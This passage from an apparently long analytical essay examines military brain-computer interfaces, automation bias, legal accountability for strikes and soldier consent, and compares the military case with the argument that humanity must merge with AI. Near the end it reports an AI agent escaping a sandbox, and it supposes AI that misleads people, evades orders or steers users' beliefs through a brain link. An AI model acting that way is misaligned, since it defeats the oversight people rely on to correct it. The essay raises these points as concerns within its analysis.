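An operator can have full authority to intervene and still not understand what is happening. In June 2009, ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had manual control from then on, but their actions put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered. Automation had left them little practice at flying in such conditions, and the many alarms made the situation very hard to recognise.

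A commander supervising a largely automated battle could face the same difficulty. The software would handle routine events and alert the commander when something unusual happened, so the commander would have to take over in the hardest situations with little recent practice. Annett and Giordano want officers to learn how AI shapes what they perceive, as well as how to operate it.

Human control also depends on the organisation around the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, which has similar automatic modes. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said that training consisted of rote drills. In some of the Patriot's 2003 shootings of friendly aircraft, a person had confirmed the machine's mistake. The Navy taught its Aegis crews to make more of the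 decisions themselves and to expect equipment to fail.

The Navy's approach led to the opposite error in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* should have trusted the machine and did not. Aegis correctly showed that an Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They shot down the airliner and killed nearly 300 people.

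### Whether a faster link would help

An interface that saves a fifth of a second on each order would give the officer at most that much longer to think. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time and still accepted random advice, so the extra time would probably make little difference. The interface could even do harm if superiors responded by speeding up the work, as the supervisor did in the chocolate factory.

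Reading the brain could be more useful for catching lapses. An interface might detect that an officer had not noticed a warning and repeat it, as the pilots' checklist system tried to do. People also produce a characteristic EEG response when they see a machine do something wrong, and a weapon could pause when its operator showed this response. Both uses would slow or stop action, so a false alarm would usually cause only a delay. Neither would detect a mistaken belief in an officer who had noticed all the relevant information.

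A decoder that favours expected orders, and so might turn "west" into "east", could also work against refusals. Suppose the software recommends a strike and the officer thinks "hold". The brain signals fit "hold" four times as well as "strike". But officers have accepted nine recommendations in ten, so the decoder starts by treating "strike" as nine times as likely. The final odds are

9 × ¼ = 2.25 to 1 in favour of "strike",

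and the decoder sends the order that the officer rejected. Each officer's past agreement with the software would make the next refusal harder to register. Engineers could make the decoder treat approval and refusal as equally likely, but it would then make more mistakes overall, because it would ignore useful information about what officers usually choose.

### When the machine writes to the brain

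A human check is most useful when the person has information that the machine lacks. Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An officer who studies separate evidence might catch 40 of the errors. If the interface instead makes the officer perceive each target as the software has classified it, the officer might catch only 5, even though a person approves every strike in both cases.

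If an interface made an approaching aircraft feel threatening, an officer might mistake the feeling for experience or instinct, because nothing in the sensation would show where it came from. Screens can mislead people too, but an officer can look away from a screen, compare it with another or ask a colleague what it shows.

Experiments with electrodes show that such influence is possible in simple cases. In a 1990 study, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. When the researchers passed a weak current through brain cells that respond to one direction, the monkeys chose that direction more often, as if more of the dots were moving that way.

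In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues described seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating one region gave the patients an urge to move, and a stronger current there made some believe they had moved when their muscles had stayed still. Stimulating another region made them move without realising it. Both experiments required direct access to the brain, and neither involved a decision as complicated as whether to attack. But they show that a person's sense of having perceived, intended or done something can be wrong when a machine is stimulating the brain.

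A device that both reads brain activity and stimulates the brain could also learn to influence its user without anyone planning it. For example, software might adjust its stimulation to help officers respond quickly, and count each quick approval as a success. If some pattern of stimulation made officers less hesitant, the software would use that pattern more. Its designers would see response times improve, and the officers would feel confident.

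Medical devices already raise a milder version of this problem. In an article in Marine Corps Times, Sternstein describes an experimental implant for people who have lost their sight. AI decodes what the user is trying to look at, converts camera images into signals for the brain, compares the intended view with the perceived one and adjusts the signals. The neuroethicist James Giordano warned that nobody monitors this continuous loop, and that the software might adapt in a way that falsified an image, delayed it or left something out.

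An enemy who got into the system could do the same deliberately. Christopher Steele, whose organisation gave $2 million towards the prototype, said it uses encryption, isolated hardware and limits on how the AI can adapt, but he shares the concern about hacking. Encryption can stop outsiders from altering a message on its way to the implant, but it can't stop authorised software from sending a false one.

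An enemy who tampered with the side of the interface that reads the officer's brain would be forging orders, which the officer could deny having given. Tampering with the side that writes to the brain would be harder to discover, because it would alter the officer's perceptions and so the reasons for giving an order, and the officer might sincerely defend the strike. Showing that a human kept authority would then require evidence from outside the officer's head, such as data from independent sensors and a record of everything the machine had written.

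These dangers grow with the capability that advocates want. A device that can only make a hand tingle can do little to mislead a commander about a battle, but one that could convey that an aircraft is an airliner could also falsely convey that it is a bomber.

### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

Whether an officer has committed a war crime depends on what the officer did, intended and knew. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. A person generally intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted the second test as requiring virtual certainty, so knowing that a decoder might fail would not normally be enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for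 attacks on civilians. The UK has joined the court, but the United States and Israel have not, and they try their own troops under national law.

An interface makes these tests harder to apply because a strike may not match what the officer meant:

| What happened | The officer's position | Who else might be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The officer chose to attack civilians and the decoder carried the order | Intent is clear, and the interface is no defence | A superior who ordered or tolerated the attack |
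| The officer noticed a target, and the decoder fired before the officer decided | No decision to attack | Whoever approved a decoder that acts early |
| The officer used a decoder known to misfire near civilians | Possibly reckless | A superior who knew of the misfires |
| The interface made a civilian car seem military | An honest mistake may rule out intent | Whoever tampered with the device or ignored a known fault |

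The second case raises the question of whether the officer acted at all. In a 2008 article in the *Cornell International Law Journal*, Stephen White argued that firing a weapon through brain activity that comes before a conscious choice might not count as the voluntary act that criminal law normally requires. Gregor Noll raised a broader objection in 2014. The law of war requires attackers to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, and Noll argued that this weighing depends on reasoning in language, which a weapon that exploits faster brain processes would bypass.

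Superiors can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule is useful when a commander ignores a unit that is abusing its weapons, but less so when a decoder makes an error, because it normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A decoder is not a subordinate, and if the officer wearing the headset had no criminal intent, there may be no crime for the superior to answer for. National law might still allow charges such as negligence or dereliction of duty.

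Legal scholars and philosophers have disagreed about a similar gap in responsibility for autonomous weapons. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if such a weapon really chose its own targets, it might be unfair to blame anyone for what it did. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, replied in 2013 that people still decide how to program and use the weapon, and are accountable for those decisions. Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm that their autonomous weapons cause, even if no one committed a crime.

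Schmitt's answer also works fairly well for neural interfaces. A commander who sends troops into a crowded town with a decoder that often fires early has made an ordinary decision with foreseeable risks. Crootof's proposal would cover many of the remaining cases, since victims would not have to prove an officer's state of mind. Both answers spread responsibility among the people who chose, approved and deployed the system, much as they would if it had no human operator, but neither shows that the officer controlled the strike. The officer could even become a scapegoat for decisions that the system largely made.

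Tracing the cause of a mistake would also be hard, as the RAND researchers warned. C2COE (2025), a NATO-accredited centre that studies command and control, notes that military actions must follow a transparent chain of command, but AI models can become so complex that their creators struggle to explain how they reach decisions. With a neural interface, investigators might have to examine the targeting software, the decoder and the officer's brain activity together.

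Supporters could reply that interfaces would make investigations easier by keeping better records. After the Patriot shootings, investigators had to reconstruct what the crews had noticed. A recording of brain signals might show that an officer had registered a warning, or had been too exhausted to do so. But a P300 brain response would not show what the officer had concluded. American courts have rejected brain scans offered as lie detection. Troops might also hesitate to wear a device that recorded evidence against them.

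A log of the machine's side would be more reliable. It could store every recommendation, every signal the device wrote, the decoder's confidence and the time of each order. Investigators could read it without interpreting anyone's thoughts, and a system with ordinary screens and buttons could keep the same kind of log.

### Legal reviews before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of its weapons.

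Headphones that only measure fatigue would probably fall outside this duty. A headset that can fire a missile is much easier to treat as part of a weapon system, and adding one to an existing missile could call for a new review. The reviewers would have to ask whether troops could direct the weapon at a specific military target, since the law forbids weapons that strike military targets and civilians without distinction.

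Reviewers usually assess a type of weapon, but a neural interface performs differently with each user, as it did in the Munich simulator. A reviewer could approve a headset after tests with ten skilled users and still know little about how well it would work for another user. The decoder might also change as it learned, so the version used in battle would differ from the one that passed the review.

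Conditions on use could address some of these problems. A reviewer might limit the time between calibrations, forbid the decoder from learning during a mission, and require each user to pass an accuracy test under stress. The reviewer might also require a separate confirmation before any lethal attack, but that would use up much of the time the interface was supposed to save.

Article 36 is also weak as a public safeguard. States conduct their own reviews and do not have to publish the results, and no international body checks their work. The reviews assess whether using the weapon would be lawful, so a device could pass even if it left its operator with little real influence over the attack.

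### Consent and implants after service

Such devices have to be tested on people before armed forces can use them in battle. Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, argue that this stage has been largely missing from the debate about enhanced troops. They want researchers to consider military necessity, the medical and military benefits and drawbacks, and the special position of soldiers as experimental subjects.

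Soldiers are in a special position when asked to consent to an interface, because they obey orders and depend on superiors for promotion. A pilot may formally volunteer knowing that those who refuse will not fly the newest aircraft. Giordano told Marine Corps Times that consent must be active and continuing, and that serving and retired troops must be able to opt out without penalty.

Armed forces have limited troops' medical choices before. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, American regulators let the Pentagon give troops certain drugs for unapproved uses without their informed consent. Congress later reserved that decision for the president. From 1998 the Pentagon ordered troops to take an anthrax vaccine, and some who refused faced courts martial. A commander might similarly treat an approved headset as standard equipment, but an order to have brain surgery would be much harder to justify.

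An implant also creates obligations that can outlast a military career. Veterans may need repairs, replacement parts and software updates for decades, unless they have another operation to remove the device. An armed force may also want to disable any connection to its secret networks.

Civilian patients have already faced both problems. Around 2020 the company Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retinas, leaving more than 350 people with implants that might be impossible to repair. In Australia, Rita Leggett wanted to keep a brain implant that warned her of epileptic seizures, but surgeons removed it after its maker ran out of money. An officer who had relied on an implant for years might feel a similar loss on leaving the service. Giordano wants troops to know, before they agree, whether care will continue if something goes wrong.

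The balance of risks is different for wounded and sick troops. The Pentagon is contributing $2.3 million to trials of a BrainGate implant that could help people with ALS to speak, and studies have linked the disease to military service. A veteran who cannot talk has much to gain from an implant and can decide without pressure from a commander. These benefits justify medical research, but they are little reason to give implants to healthy officers who can already speak.

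### Monitoring troops' brains

Neurable's project for the US Air Force avoids these surgical risks. The company's $500 consumer headphones compare the wearer's brain waves with patterns Neurable has linked to good and bad concentration, and an app suggests a "Brain Break" when concentration drops. For the Air Force, Neurable will compare people's EEG with their performance under different conditions, such as how well they remember things with and without enough sleep. William Aue of the Air Force Research Laboratory thinks many service members would like a fatigue monitor if it made them more effective.

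Adam Molnar, the company's co-founder, said the feedback is "informational and user-centered". The government's record of the award, *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), describes a wider purpose. The system would collect EEG from one headset worn on duty and another worn off duty, and look for stress, mental fatigue, slow reactions and signs of brain injury. It would give immediate feedback "for both the soldier and commander". The project runs until February 2027.

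Troops might welcome a private warning that they are too tired to fly, but they may not if their commander receives it too, or if the data cover an evening at home. Sean Pauzauskie is a neurologist at the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data. He worries that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains do not respond to the training. EEG can also reveal conditions such as epilepsy, which could end a pilot's career.

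Neurable says it discards the EEG data it does not need and encrypts the rest in transit, and the Air Force laboratory removes names during experiments. Jared Genser, the foundation's co-founder, replied that better AI may eventually link anonymous recordings to the people whose brain activity was recorded. Only four American states, California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana, protect neural data in their consumer privacy laws.

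Defenders of these devices can point out that a headset can be taken off, which is an advantage over an implant. But removing it does not recover data that others have already copied, and a soldier under orders may not be free to remove it. Some headsets also stimulate the brain with electric current, and Moreno and colleagues describe reports that Navy SEALs at five sites tried one. They argue that a device worn on the skin may be equivalent to an implant if it changes how a person thinks.

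Monitoring could eventually affect who is allowed to command. Suppose a headset detects signs that the officer on duty is exhausted and automatically locks the weapon controls. The lock may prevent a terrible mistake if the reading is right, but a wrong reading would mean that software has removed the human from the loop in the middle of an attack. It would be safer to send a warning to a second officer, who could speak to the first and decide whether to take over.

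## How the military case compares with the claim that humanity must merge with AI

A neural headset might help an officer control a weapon for the length of a mission. Some technology leaders make the much larger claim that humanity must merge with AI to stay in control of it. Military writers have borrowed from this argument, and both the 2017 *Proceedings* article and the RAND study cited Elon Musk.

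### What advocates of a merger say

Musk bases his argument on bandwidth, the speed at which people and computers can communicate. In September 2026 he told China's state broadcaster that people communicate at about 100 bits per second at most, while computers exchange trillions, according to *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. He said that even a friendly AI would find talking to people like talking to trees. He thinks anything that speeds up human communication will improve alignment, the match between what AI does and what people want. He conceded that present implants are far slower than he has in mind.

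By Musk's figures, a computer that sends a trillion bits per second is 10 billion times as fast as a person. An interface that made people a hundred times faster would still leave the computer 100 million times ahead, so matching its speed cannot be the aim. A better version of the argument is that AI has to learn what people want, and a slow channel forces it to guess. Someone who asks AI to redesign a city's bus network can mention only a few of the things that matter to passengers, and a faster channel might convey more.

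Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, started from a different worry. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and that a merger with AI is probably the best outcome people can hope for. Otherwise humanity might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For*). A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and then is no longer needed. Altman's merger does not require an implant. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he thought it might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot.

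Altman's recent statements give the merger a smaller role. He wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people would probably "plug in" to fast brain interfaces. But his plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) began with solving the alignment problem. If developers follow that order, AI will already do what people want before anyone plugs in, so people will not need the interface to keep it under control.

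In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives Merge Labs' mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", but does not claim that people need such devices to control AI. In May, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people", a statement that The Nation (2026) contrasted with his earlier talk of merging.

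Then, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting AI's capabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman wrote on X that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety measures increased and "as human capabilities grow". Brain interfaces might increase human capabilities, but under this rule any gain would also permit more capable AI, so the gap between people and AI would not necessarily close.

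Other writers still treat a merger as necessary. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says it is hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without several breakthroughs, including an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". Musk may doubt that a merger will be enough. According to *Elon Musk on AI*, a summary by the forum user SmokingJoe (2026), he told The Economist in July 2026 that he doubted people would still be in control in ten years. He compared the possible gap between AI and people to that between people and chimpanzees.

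### DARPA's use of the word

Arati Prabhakar, who directed DARPA until 2017, gave two examples in a Wired essay about humans and machines merging. At Harvard, Peter Sorger and Ben Gyori were trying to find out why a melanoma drug stops working after a few months. They typed in an idea about how three proteins interact, and the computer generated hundreds of equations, tested the consequences and gave them a new idea to pursue. In Utah, Doug Fleenor, who had lost both hands in an electrical accident, moved a virtual hand across a picture of a wooden door and felt the wood through electrodes connected to his nerves.

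The cancer researchers used a keyboard, and Fleenor's device restored a lost sense. Neither example involves keeping control of AI. After leaving DARPA, Prabhakar imagined connecting people's brains to increase empathy. Nextgov's *DARPA's Ex-Leader's Speculative Dream of Mind-Melding Empathy* (2017) describes this as a civilian dream and roughly the opposite of the agency's usual scenarios. Her successor, Walker (2017), made an argument about ability a year before DARPA announced N3, telling the Senate that neurotechnology might let people learn faster, remember more and "interact seamlessly" with computers.

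Defense One (2018) reported that DARPA had dreamed for decades of merging people and machines, and that officials began to describe the work as healing when mind-controlled weapons became bad publicity. If so, the agency's public reasons are unreliable evidence of its actual motives, and the later claim that N3 would keep commanders meaningfully involved warrants the same caution.

### The two arguments side by side

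The military argument's five premises all have counterparts in the merger argument:

| Premise | Military argument | Merger argument |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Some combat will outrun unaided people | AI will outrun people, and outthink them, in almost everything |
| Authority | Commanders must keep authority over force | People must keep control of their future, or at least a place in it |
| Bottleneck | Fingers, eyes and ears are too slow | Speech and typing are too slow |
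| Judgement | The order is still the commander's own | The merged person's wishes are still that person's own |
| Necessity | Nothing else keeps commanders in charge as well | People who do not merge will lose control or relevance |

The two arguments differ most in their assumptions about speed. A commander who falls behind a cyber attack could usually understand it by replaying it slowly, but extra time might not help people understand what a superintelligence does. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years when AI proved it in November 2026, and a faster connection to a computer would not have given them the proof.

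The two arguments also involve different kinds of AI. Targeting software that an army owns does not resist when an officer rejects its advice, but the merger argument extends to AI with aims of its own, which might mislead people or evade their orders. A neural interface could clearly convey a person's refusal to such a system but could not make it obey. This difference is narrowing as armed forces explore teams of AI agents. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

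The military argument is also much easier to test. N3 had a budget, a schedule, technical targets and a final military task. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first large funding round. That is about twice the highest published figure for N3, but OpenAI's announcement of the investment includes no deadline or performance target. An advocate of merging can therefore treat N3's failure to produce a public, working headset as a setback for one small programme, and nobody can say what result would count against the larger claim.

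A soldier can take off a headset after the mission, as DARPA intended, so it is possible to compare the same person's decisions with and without it. A lasting merger would not allow this comparison, and someone who had depended on the link for years might no longer be able to manage without it.

"Human control" also means different things in the two arguments. Altman hoped for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but an army uses its weapons against another team. A headset that keeps a general in charge of a drone swarm gives no control to the people underneath the drones, and little to the troops who must carry out the general's orders. A merger with AI could likewise leave most people under the control of whoever owned the best interfaces, or the software that ran them.

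### A true merger or better equipment

The best reason to call the military case an instance of the merger argument is that a merger might consist of many small steps. A force could begin by linking commanders to its air defences, then plan its other operations around the speed this allowed. Commanders could still take the headset off, but the force would depend on it. If Altman is right that the merge happens slowly, an early stage might look like this. The reasoning is also the same, since DARPA's Al Emondi wanted a faster link because commanders might otherwise be unable to keep up with machines.

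On the other hand, soldiers already use radios and night-vision goggles without merging with them. A pilot whose hands are busy would want another way to give commands even if AI stopped improving. If merging includes typing ideas into a cancer model, as in Prabhakar's essay, then people have been merging with computers since the first keyboards. In that sense, the claim that humanity must merge with AI is true but doesn't support the case for brain interfaces.

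Even the best-known example of merging with AI looks much like equipment. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE, describes Noland Arbaugh, who in 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, as the closest thing to a cyborg. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down and had used a stick in his mouth to operate a screen. The implant let him move a cursor by thinking, which gave him back a great deal of independence. But it sends his intentions to a computer outside his head and does not combine his thinking with an AI's.

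Emondi's argument is best understood as a narrow version of the merger argument, because it applies the same reasoning about control to particular tasks. Werner Dahm's Air Force study came closer to describing a merger, since he expected the boundary between human and machine to blur by 2030, but his reasons were cost and performance, not control. Most of the projects that armed forces have paid for, from fatigue-sensing headphones to the Australian robot dog, are equipment rather than attempts to merge people with machines.

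### Bostrom's objections and the replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most influential case against brain interfaces in *Superintelligence* (2014). *SRG 4*, a guide for an online reading group, explains that he considered them as one of several routes to superintelligence, along with biological enhancement and better-organised networks of people and machines. He thought healthy people were unlikely to use implants widely soon.

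Bostrom's reasoning was partly medical. Besides the usual risks of surgery, electrodes can move, and some Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants had lost verbal fluency and memory. The military case supports him on this point, because DARPA created its N3 program to spare healthy troops an operation, and none of the program's teams publicly produced a substitute for surgical implants.

Bostrom also argued that people can get most of the benefits of an implant through their ordinary senses. The eye already takes in millions of bits per second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. Advocates of implants reply that a brain could learn to make sense of a new stream of signals, as an infant's brain learns to see. Bostrom answered that engineers could then present the same information to the eyes or ears. Military engineers have mostly relied on the ordinary senses.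 Maven put scattered intelligence on one screen, BAE's helmet projects information onto a visor, and Brainflight used vibrating pads on the skin.

Musk's better reply is that the eyes are an input, and output is the slow part. Bostrom's point about vision does not address this, but the estimate of about 10 bits per second for deliberate human behaviour does, because it suggests that the limit lies mostly in thinking rather than in moving the fingers.

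Bostrom's most far-reaching objection was that extra data would do little good unless the rest of the brain could process it faster. Upgrading all the parts that process it would amount to replacing most of the brain with a machine. Anyone who could build that machine would already have human-level AI and would not need to implant it in a person. The cockpit in the 2017 *Proceedings* article illustrates the problem, because software that could do so much of the pilot's thinking could nearly fly the mission alone.

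Progress since 2014 has weakened another of Bostrom's doubts. He emphasised that each brain stores ideas in its own way, so a computer could not simply read them off. AI decoders can now learn one person's signals well enough to produce text at 56 words a minute. But they detect attempts to speak, after the person has already put an idea into words, and reading the idea itself is harder.

Advocates can also reply that Bostrom was asking whether interfaces would produce superintelligence, and that keeping control might require much less. A commander who needs to stop a drone half a second before impact does not have to be cleverer than its software. This reply helps the military argument, at least for emergencies that a person has already recognised. It helps the merger argument less, because the hardest part of controlling a much more intelligent system may be recognising that something is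 wrong.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a different objection in *Human Compatible* (2019). He suggested that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. They could build safer machines instead. Officers who limit a weapon before launching it follow the same principle. But a navy cannot set limits on an enemy's missiles, and competing AI companies have a similar problem. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Rivalry weakens Russell's objection most where the rivals cannot make or check an agreement.

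Some critics object to the goal of merging with AI. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in Truthdig that a real merger would mean the disappearance of humanity. Another philosopher, Susan Schneider, warned in 2019 that someone who replaced too much of their brain with AI might cease to exist, leaving behind a machine that merely resembled them. The military version is easier to defend in this respect, because a removable headset avoids this danger almost entirely.

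### What the human part would contribute

A merger joins a machine that engineers keep improving to a brain that they do not. Suppose that a commander can properly consider 60 recommendations an hour and the software produces 600, so a person examines one in ten. If the software's output doubles every year, the share halves every year. An interface that made the commander *g* times as fast would restore the original share, but the software would cancel the gain after

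T = log₂g years.

If the machine's output doubled every year, a tenfold improvement for the commander would last about 3.3 years. Saving a fifth of a second on a half-second reaction would make the commander 1.67 times as fast, a gain that would last about nine months. On a two-minute targeting decision, the same saving would last less than a day. Any other steady rate of growth in the machine's output would also eventually cancel these gains. The commander could keep up for longer by letting software do some of the thinking, but then less of the judgement would be human.

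People might contribute knowledge that the machine lacks. For example, an officer may know that a building has become a school since the last satellite photograph. Such knowledge is valuable today but an uncertain basis for a permanent merger, because better sensors and more capable AI will probably make such cases rarer, much as better programs did in chess.

Advocates' better answer is that people contribute the purposes. A patient can decide whether to have an operation without knowing as much as the surgeon, and the decision counts because it is the patient's life. A government gives a commander authority without requiring the commander to be the best strategist available. People might likewise set the goals for AI that is much more intelligent than they are.

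People's goals change slowly and take few words to express, so speech and a keyboard will usually be enough to direct an AI that carries them out faithfully. If the AI is not faithful, a faster link will not fix that, and a link that writes to the brain will give the AI a new way to change what people want. Choosing the goals gives people little control if the AI controls what they believe about its actions.

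This leaves some room for Musk's argument, because AI might try to follow people's wishes but often misunderstand them. Brain signals could then provide useful evidence of what people want. An assistant that detected its user's surprise or disapproval could stop and ask what was wrong, and developers could use many such corrections to train it. A weapon could also pause when its operator's EEG suggested an error. Both interfaces would only read the brain, and they would help by slowing the machine down.
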